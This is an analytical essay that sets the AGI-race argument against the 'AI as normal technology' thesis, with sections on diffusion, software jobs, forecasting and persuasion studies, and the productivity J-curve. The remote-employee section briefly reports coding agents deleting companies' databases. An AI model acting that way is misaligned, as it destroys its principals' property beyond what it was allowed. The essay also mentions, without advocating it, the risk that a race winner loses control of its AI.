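# AI as Normal Technology and the Case Against an AGI Race

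## The race argument and the normal-technology reply

Several companies that build large language models want to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable cognitive work. The race argument, which many strategists in the United States accept, is that the first state to reach AGI will gain a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up, so the United States must get there before China. Its best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, answer that AI is a "normal technology". However powerful it becomes, they expect it to spread and take effect over decades, as electricity and computers did, and they think people can keep control of it throughout.

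Part of the disagreement over an AGI race comes from differing definitions of AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and suggest that the gap between it and humans could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor quote OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object that this describes the state of the world, not a property of a machine. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so laboratory tests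 of the model cannot settle the question.

### The race argument

The argument has four links:

1. The jump. AI reaches AGI, AGI takes over the work of AI researchers, and superintelligence follows within months or a few years.
2. The conversion. The state that controls superintelligence quickly turns it into economic output and military strength.
3. The lead. Rivals cannot close the gap, so the advantage is decisive.
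4. The policy. A state that sees this coming should race to be first, restrict what its rivals can obtain, and bring AI development under central control.

The fullest version of the race argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that he expects AGI as soon as 2027, and he thinks superintelligence could follow about a year later. According to AI Law Wiki's summary, he imagines superintelligent systems making a century of discoveries in a decade, machines taking over physical as well as cognitive labour, and a lead of even months potentially giving one country an overwhelming military advantage. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he promises the leader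 a "decisive economic and military advantage" and concludes that "the United States must win".

His case for a lead rests partly on safety, so a critic who answers only the claim about dominance leaves part of it unanswered. He thinks controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem and expects the period around superintelligence's arrival to be volatile, so he wants democratic states far enough ahead to have a margin for error. He also thinks only American leadership could produce a workable nonproliferation regime, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI.

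Five months later the idea reached Congress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made 32 recommendations in its annual report of November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the top one was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission described AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what other writers call superintelligence. Under this definition there is no separate jump from AGI to superintelligence, because a state with AGI already has what Aschenbrenner expects AGI to build. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commissioners'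 view that the two countries were "neck and neck" in critical and emerging technologies.

The argument also affected executive branch policy. According to The Wire China, the desire for an AGI lead over China reportedly helped motivate the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls and a rule limiting worldwide access to American technology. The Trump administration at first seemed more doubtful about AGI and superintelligence and cared more about keeping American chips and software dominant worldwide, but it kept the zero-sum language.

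President Donald Trump stated the race argument's conclusion without arguing for it at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins" (RedState, 2026). He was also renaming the field, with American government documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" from then on. His term therefore covers every AI system now in use, and his version of the race sets no threshold for winning. He claimed that the United States was leading China "by a lot", as The Straits Times (2026) reported, and repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax. He rejected any global scheme of control. At home he promised to encourage the technology and leave any correction to the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies, a looser approach than the central control that other advocates of the race want.

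### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They offer the phrase as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence or a separate species does not help people understand its effects. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic policy. They recommend that governments treat AI as a normal technology by gathering evidence, regulating particular uses, and building resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

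Narayanan and Kapoor present the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A race advocate could accept that median and still want insurance against faster outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor resist this reasoning because they think nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to those outcomes. They also decline to guess what comes after the advanced but still controllable AI they describe. Similarly, an observer of the early Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers.

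The forecast of decades comes from the history of general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions; electricity, computers and the internet are the standard cases. Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages in the progress of such a technology:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
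- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes to the structure of firms, to social norms and to the law.

In legal work, for example, a language model that can write legal prose is an invention, and a drafting tool that checks the model's citations against a law firm's own files is an innovation. Adoption happens when a firm chooses to use the tool. Diffusion happens as the profession changes its billing, its training of junior lawyers and its liability rules around such tools. A company might improve the underlying model every few months while the profession takes twenty years to adopt the tools and make these changes.

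The word "normal" has misled many readers into thinking that Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI unimportant. Electricity and the internet are also normal in their sense. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that they do not mean "mundane or predictable". They point out that AI companions, and chatbots that feed users' delusions, surprised most observers, and they expect the interaction between people and machines to produce more such surprises. They also did not predict that AI models would stop improving. Some readers had moved towards their view because they were disappointed with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned these readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis.

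In a 2026 interview for Persuasion, Yascha Mounk objected to Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. Narayanan replied that if AI transformed the economy within a year or two, the usual policy tools, such as helping people learn new skills and find new jobs, would be useless because none of them works that fast. Over decades they can work, provided that governments react faster than they did to social media, where research and policy took more than ten years to catch up. "Normal" therefore describes the speed of the change and the tools that are enough to manage it, so a technology can be normal in this sense and still remake most people's working lives.

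Narayanan and Kapoor have since reduced the thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of steps connects a gain in AI capability to its effect on society. Benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, and each step gives people a chance to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say this holds even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, and they call it a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost tautological. That claim is too weak to defeat the race argument, because a determined government might still complete the steps quickly. The forecast that the steps will take decades does contradict Aschenbrenner, but it needs its own evidence.

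### Two meanings of "arms race"

The two camps mean different things by "arms race". For Narayanan and Kapoor, it is a scenario in which companies, governments or militaries compete to deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, so that reckless actors drive out careful ones. They are concerned with accidents. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all ran such races in the past, skimping on safety while other people suffered the harm, until regulation made the companies answer for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to work for AI too, sector by sector. They give self-driving cars as a modern example. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind.

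Strategists use "race" to mean a contest between states for dominance, in which each side cares about its power relative to the other. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises American policy for treating AI competition as an arms race of this kind, and the papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine how such a contest could affect international stability. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

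In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries, because a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear reactors, since the danger from reactors fell on the people who lived nearby. This is a good point about accidents, but it does not answer Aschenbrenner, who worries about what a rival would do on purpose. The essay also explicitly excludes military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to him directly in *AGI is not a milestone*.

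A contest for dominance can also cause the careless deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Rendall and colleagues argue that rushing to AGI risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation, and cite the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no indication that governments would accept less safety at home so that their AI industry could win globally. Their observation was about the use of AI, and talk of removing barriers does not prove that anyone is using it haphazardly. Still, the American rhetoric of 2026 makes their observation less secure.

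### Where the reply meets the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor contest all four links, with unequal confidence. They are most tentative about the jump. They expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, held back by computing costs, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they concede that recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, may prove possible, and they want early warning systems for it. Expert opinion gives some support to the rapid-takeoff view, which is that such a loop will bring a jump within months or a few years. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined forecast gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become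 over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are little more than a reason to keep the possibility open.

"AI as Normal Technology" focuses on how AI capability turns into power. It argues that even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, innovation and diffusion would still happen at human speed, because firms have to build products, train workers and reorganise, and lawmakers have to settle new rules. This argument applies most directly to economic power. It is less clear that it covers a weapon or a cyberattack, which a single agency might use without waiting for anyone else.

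"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a lead in AI capabilities is hard to keep because they spread quickly between countries. Hundreds of thousands of specialists, most of them in private companies, have the relevant knowledge, which is too many people for it to stay secret. The paper estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. It places the lasting American advantage in diffusion, the adoption of AI across the economy, because China trailed in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

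The race argument requires a lead that lasts longer than the conversion takes, so people who agree that China is a few months behind can still disagree about whether those months matter. On Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, the lead lasts months and the conversion takes decades, so arriving first is worth little. On Aschenbrenner's figures, superintelligence would pack a century of discovery into a decade, so a lead of six to twelve months would equal five to ten years of ordinary progress. A state that could field that many years' worth of new weapons at once would be formidable, but it would still have to test and manufacture them, and a rival that reached superintelligence a year later would have the same acceleration.

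The policy has two sets of critics. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restriction and centralisation because they doubt that governments could enforce limits on who obtains AI, and because they think concentrating the technology in a few hands would make society more fragile. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a rapid jump seriously but still oppose racing. They argue that at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. They also argue that fear of falling behind could provoke a war, and that the winner might lose control of what it built. China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, they add, so an American push could start the race it is meant to win. Their objection would hold even if AI advanced faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

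## Why a more capable model does not change the economy at once

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the delay to come early, while developers turn a method into a product that works reliably and that somebody responsible is willing to trust. Some would come later, when firms reorganise around the technology, as factory owners had to do with electric power.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

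Organisations adopt AI slowly where a mistake can hurt someone. For an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they report that most of these systems run regressions, a decades-old technique, on a small set of hand-picked variables. They found none that used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

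One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The model had therefore learned partly from doctors' own diagnoses, which weren't available when it had to warn them in advance. A more capable model could have made the same mistake, since the fault lay in the data. Hospitals did adopt the tool, though, so the episode is a good reason for them to be cautious but weaker evidence that they already are.

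Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system can often do a task long before people can rely on it to do so. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle more realistic roads, which produced better data, which improved the software. That loop took more than two decades because engineers could not safely add many cars to the road in each round. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel, have a milder form of the problem. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a fifty-step job without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time if nobody catches its errors. A botched booking does less harm than a crash, but enough that a travel company will not let an agent learn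 by trial and error on its customers.

Developers also lack much of the information they need, because organisations never write it down. An insurer's staff may know which brokers exaggerate or which rules their colleagues ignore, and no model can learn this from documents. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers have to go through trial, error and improvement separately in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. Privacy concerns and data-protection rules make it harder to share what they learn. More general models reduce this work in some fields, such as translation, but social media companies still write roughly a million lines of code around the general models that rank their feeds.

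Limits on experiments with patients constrain medical discovery, a point Narayanan and Kapoor raise against OpenAI's definition of AGI. They say the same of economic policy, where AI would also have to learn by trying things on people. They think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are a poor measure of how useful a model will be at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. Practising law also involves preparing filings, where there is no single right answer and good lawyers disagree about strategy. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI could do them are the hardest to grade, so test designers tend to leave them out. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model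 would run a case. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies that measure how much professionals gain from using a tool in realistic conditions. As of 2025 they judged those gains real but mostly modest, with substantial job losses in only a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation.

"AI as Normal Technology" also gives an economic reason to expect gradual change. Once a machine can do a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. The threshold for AGI therefore keeps shifting, because automation changes which work is economically valuable.

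### Software engineering

These limits should be weakest in software. Few regulations apply to it, the work is already digital, and programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. By 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at some firms. When Snap laid off about 1,000 people that April, its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI and said it generated 65 percent of the company's new code.

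Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that the share of code written by AI is almost no evidence of whether firms still need engineers. They examined layoffs that companies or the press had blamed on AI, including those at Snap. They point out that an activist investor had been pressing Snap to cut costs, and that the cuts did not fall mainly on programmers; 150 of the jobs were in various roles in the augmented reality division. They found similar discrepancies in the other layoffs.

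Narayanan and Kapoor argue that writing code was never the slow part of software development. A 2019 paper found that developers in existing studies spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. The two describe the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, weighing users' needs, the market and sometimes the law. They then write the code. Finally, they test, integrate and maintain it, and take responsibility for it when it breaks. AI has shortened the middle step, but deciding and delivering still require people who understand the system and the business.

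The paper's best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eight-fold increase in lines of code written but only 30 percent more releases. The gap suggests that something other than the speed of writing code limits output, but it doesn't show what. Agents may write longer code than people would, or teams may not yet have learned to test and release software at the new pace, in which case releases would catch up later.

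Narayanan and Kapoor say that capability improvements alone will not make the outer layers thinner. Yet one of their reasons for keeping people in the delivery layer would weaken as AI improved. They argue that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping critical code without full testing would threaten a software team's survival. Some supervision is plainly needed because of this unreliability. In SWE-chat, a dataset of developers working with coding agents, only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in what users saved to their projects. When developers let the agent work largely unsupervised, the code introduced security flaws at nine times the human-only rate. The developers had volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical, but better agents could presumably improve both numbers.

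Employment has changed gradually, as the normal-technology view predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Federal Reserve economists, who found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out self-employed programmers, so the true effect may be smaller. If the slowdown lasted ten years, the workforce would be about a quarter smaller than without AI. That would be a large change, but it would come mainly through slower hiring, with few sudden mass layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create enough new demand to keep engineers in work, possibly more of them than today. Programming has followed that pattern since 1950, but we cannot infer from this that people, rather than AI, will meet the new demand.

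### Can AI far outperform people who use AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons between a machine and an unaided person are misleading, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. They argue that power matters more, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and a person has more of it when working with AI. On this view, there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

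"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that AI can outperform people where speed decides the result. In chess, a person teamed with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. But the paper argues that few real tasks resemble chess. In many tasks, some error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

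Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, and his co-authors dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. They accept that some error is irreducible, but they see no reason for the limit to sit at the human level. The best forecasters of 1980 were professional pundits, and since then superforecasters, teams of superforecasters and better statistical tools have each raised the standard. Anyone who declared a ceiling at any point in that history would have been wrong, though this does not show how much room for improvement remains. The reply also concedes that forecasting was a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose. By the autumn of 2026 there was evidence on both predictions.

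### The forecasting prediction

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran the test closest to the prediction between January and April 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of leading AI bots into another, and compared the teams on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the humans did better, the bots scored −1.25 (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), a narrow loss that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot when scored individually.

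On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and all resolved within about four months. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

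A third piece of evidence is in dispute. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving models are being compared with fixed human scores. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair.

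None of these results refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In the Metaculus test, AI did about as well as a team on questions from many subjects, and in the Cup it beat a mixed field of individuals. The Cup still casts some doubt on their broader claim about people who work with AI, because forecasters already use AI for research, and some of those who lost probably did.

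If skilled people really are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, the bots should now stall at about the level of a good human team. That prediction will fail soon if they keep improving at anything like the pace of the past year. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but not yet on the conditional questions a government would most need answered, such as how a change in policy would affect crime.

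AI forecasters could matter even if they only match humans. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. It also reports that developers improve a bot by giving it only the information available before some past event, checking its prediction, changing its instructions and running it again, as often as they like. The winner of the Cup spent less than 150 hours building his bot. This repeated testing is much closer to AlphaZero's practice games than to the development of self-driving cars, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account of speed limits would predict rapid progress in forecasting, even though that progress threatens their prediction about how good AI forecasting can get.

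### The persuasion prediction

Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Each participant chatted by text with either an AI or a human. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did.

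The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, and slowing the AI down closed it. When the AI had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and take as long to send them, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from making more claims, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect.

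The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else. AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

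The experiment is good evidence that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion in general, at least in text conversations between strangers. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. People give up nothing when they change an opinion about policy in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving up a £20 bonus to charity is a weak test, because people often give to charity willingly, and a donation of up to £1 is weaker still. Their claim also concerns people who have AI's help, whereas the experiment compared AI with people working without it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that no persuader could use AI-written text.

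A proper test of AI persuasion would have to get people to do something that harmed them, and no ethics board is likely to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit on experiments with people to slow AI down. Evidence may have to come from crime instead, for example from whether AI-run scams take more money per victim than human ones.

The 2026 results weaken an assumption behind the predictions more than the predictions themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. In persuasion, the AI's measured advantage over coached experts disappeared when the researchers took away its speed. In forecasting, *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes AI's main advantage to the amount of research it can do, since it does in half an hour what would take the author a week. Narayanan and Kapoor did allow for "limited patience" as a minor human weakness.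 It now looks like a major one, and it may matter in any job that rewards reading more and answering faster.

### Alexander's case for fast diffusion

The AI Futures Project reply also disputes the speed limits. Alexander and his co-authors think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Doctors may have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Nobody had to convene a hospital committee or buy a system. Alexander reports that he and his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. He argues that language models spread this way because they are general and somewhat like people, so a lawyer can consult one much as she would consult a paralegal.

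This is a good objection to the list of 50 decision systems, most of which belong to an earlier kind of AI, but it is weaker evidence of economic change. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has adopted AI, but she still sees the patient and signs the prescription, and the hospital still has the same staff and rules. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, adoption has been faster than diffusion. In software, too, adoption has been very fast, while the number of finished products has grown much more slowly.

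Alexander and his co-authors ask why self-driving cars should take decades to learn to drive when some teenagers are passable after ten or twenty hours. They attribute the difference to data efficiency, how much a learner gets out of each example, and expect AI to improve at it. If they are right, the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could run much faster. But a fault in a company's software, unlike a teenager's mistake, can appear in every car the company runs. Serious crashes are also rare per mile, so proving a car safe takes a great many miles, however quickly it learned to drive.

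The reply concedes that factories and other industrial uses face more barriers. Its case for rapid change depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. If they can adopt AI quickly, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not protect a rival state.

### AI as a remote employee

The comparison with a paralegal leads to a stronger argument, based on Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a firm as a new employee would. A firm has to arrange its work around an electric motor or an ordinary computer program, but mostly not around a new remote employee, who reads the files, asks colleagues how things are done and adapts. An AI that could do the same would pick up unwritten knowledge and need much less custom software. It could also carry out the adoption itself by connecting the firm's databases, rewriting its procedures and training its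 staff. The firm could run a thousand copies once one had learned a job.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would remain the bottleneck wherever nobody can specify the work in advance. They point out that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows that saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly large part of the effort. The people doing the outsourced work are already as capable as the AI in the remote-worker argument is meant to be, yet their clients still have to decide what to ask for and check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones.

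AI workers do seem to need human direction, but giving it need not be slow. Firms bring in remote workers within weeks, and one client can direct a large team. Even if the few people instructing thousands of AI workers were a bottleneck, their firm could still get far more done than it does today.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely heavily on accountability. They expect firms to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want law and professional norms to reinforce this. They argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable even if the technical barriers disappear, so this part of their answer is as much a recommendation as a forecast. A government that believed it was in a race might choose differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think the recent cases of coding agents deleting companies' databases made the news because such carelessness is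 unusual, but they say nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised AI is becoming more common in high-stakes work.

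## The productivity J-curve: costs before gains

The best-known evidence that firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology comes from electric power. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until about 1920. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used this delay to explain why measured productivity was growing so slowly in his own day despite major inventions in microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on his account for the forecast in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

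### What factories had to change

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the change from the point of view of the engineers who carried it out. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so owners had to line the machines up beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

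Most of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so these savings came to less than 1 percent of total cost.

The main benefit came when factory owners put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. This let them arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the building, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried heavy shafting. Narayanan and Kapoor, following David, add that firms in each industry had to experiment to find new ways of organising and controlling production. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms also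 had to change how they hired and trained them.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, rose by about half in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of electric-powered factory that saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker. Electricity accounted for half of productivity growth in manufacturing during the 1920s, according to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019).

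### The equation

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics distort this kind of history. A firm that installs a new technology must also make complementary investments, such as training staff and redesigning their work. These create intangible capital, such as know-how and procedures, that helps the firm produce more in later years. National accounts measure this capital poorly, so productivity growth looks too low while firms are building it and too high once they are using it. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

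The usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it like this:

m = y − (c × k) − (w × n)

Here m is measured productivity growth and y is measured output growth. Capital and labour grow at rates k and n, and c and w are the shares of output paid to them. If output grows by 3 percent and extra machines and hours account for 2 points of that, productivity has grown by 1 percent.

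Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, sets out the corrected version, which gives true productivity growth, t:

t = (1 − h) × [y − (c × k) − (w × n) − (v × u)] + (h × i)

This adds four quantities:

- h is the share of true total output that consists of uncounted intangible investment.
- i is the growth rate of that investment.
- u is the growth rate of the stock of intangible capital.
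- v is the payment to that capital, as a share of measured output.

The last term, h × i, adds the missing output. Early on, employees spend many hours on retraining and reorganisation. Their hours count as labour in the official figures, but much of what they produce does not count as output, so measured productivity is too low. The term v × u subtracts the missing input. Later, the accumulated know-how helps to produce goods that statisticians do count, but they don't count the know-how itself as an input. They attribute its contribution to a general rise in efficiency, so measured productivity is too high. Counted goods are only part of total output, so the factor 1 − h gives their growth only part of the weight.

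Nobody observes u or v directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore assume that intangible capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital. They also allow for a common shortcut, in which statisticians treat all income that does not go to workers as a return on ordinary capital. The equation then reduces to:

t = (1 − h) × m + h × (i − k)

Suppose h is 5 percent, measured productivity grows by 0.5 percent, ordinary capital by 3 percent and uncounted investment by 20 percent. True productivity growth is then about 1.3 percent, more than twice the measured rate. Some years later, measured productivity is growing by 2 percent and ordinary capital by 4 percent, but uncounted investment has stopped growing. True productivity growth is now 1.7 percent, less than the measured rate.

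### A worked example

Suppose an economy with a constant workforce and constant equipment produces 100 a year. For three years it diverts 5 a year into reorganisation that the statistics leave out, and in the fourth year it produces 112.

| Year | Measured output | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5% | 0% |
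| 2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 112 | 0 | 112 | +17.9% | +12% |

The official figures show a fall, two flat years and a boom, although the economy never produced less than 100. Measured output is correct in year 4, but its growth is overstated because it starts from 95. Measured productivity is also too high in year 4, because it ignores the 15 of intangible capital that the economy has built up by then. A normal return on that capital of, say, 10 percent would account for 1.5 of the extra 12, so efficiency has risen by about 10.5.

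Correct accounting removes the dip in years 1 to 3, but true output still does not rise until year 4.

### The estimates for computers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the stock market to estimate uncounted investment. If investors value a firm at much more than the cost of its recorded assets, the difference may be intangible capital. Syverson reports that each dollar of research and development spending was associated with about two dollars of market value, which suggests about one dollar of unrecorded assets. The researchers did not have firm-level data on computer spending, so they relied on an earlier study, which found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value (standard error $4). They used $10 in their main calculation and also tried $5, $3 and $2.

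For hardware, they found that the true level of productivity in 2016 was 3.7 percent higher than the official one. That gap had built up over almost 50 years, averaging less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. For software, the gap was 12.4 percent. In the published article, adjusting for both hardware and software put productivity 15.9 percent above the official measure at the end of 2017. Syverson thinks hardware has passed the point where the error reverses, so official figures have recently overstated growth, but he is less sure about software. Research and development produced only a small error because firms had invested in it at a steady rate for decades, which kept i − k in the equation close to zero.

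These results depend heavily on stock prices. If investors overvalue technology companies, the method counts their optimism as investment. The software figure also depends on the assumed $10, for which the evidence is loose. Even if the correction is accurate, it does not explain why productivity growth has been slow since 2004. Syverson finds that it makes the slowdown larger, at least through 2018.

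### Evidence from firms that adopted AI

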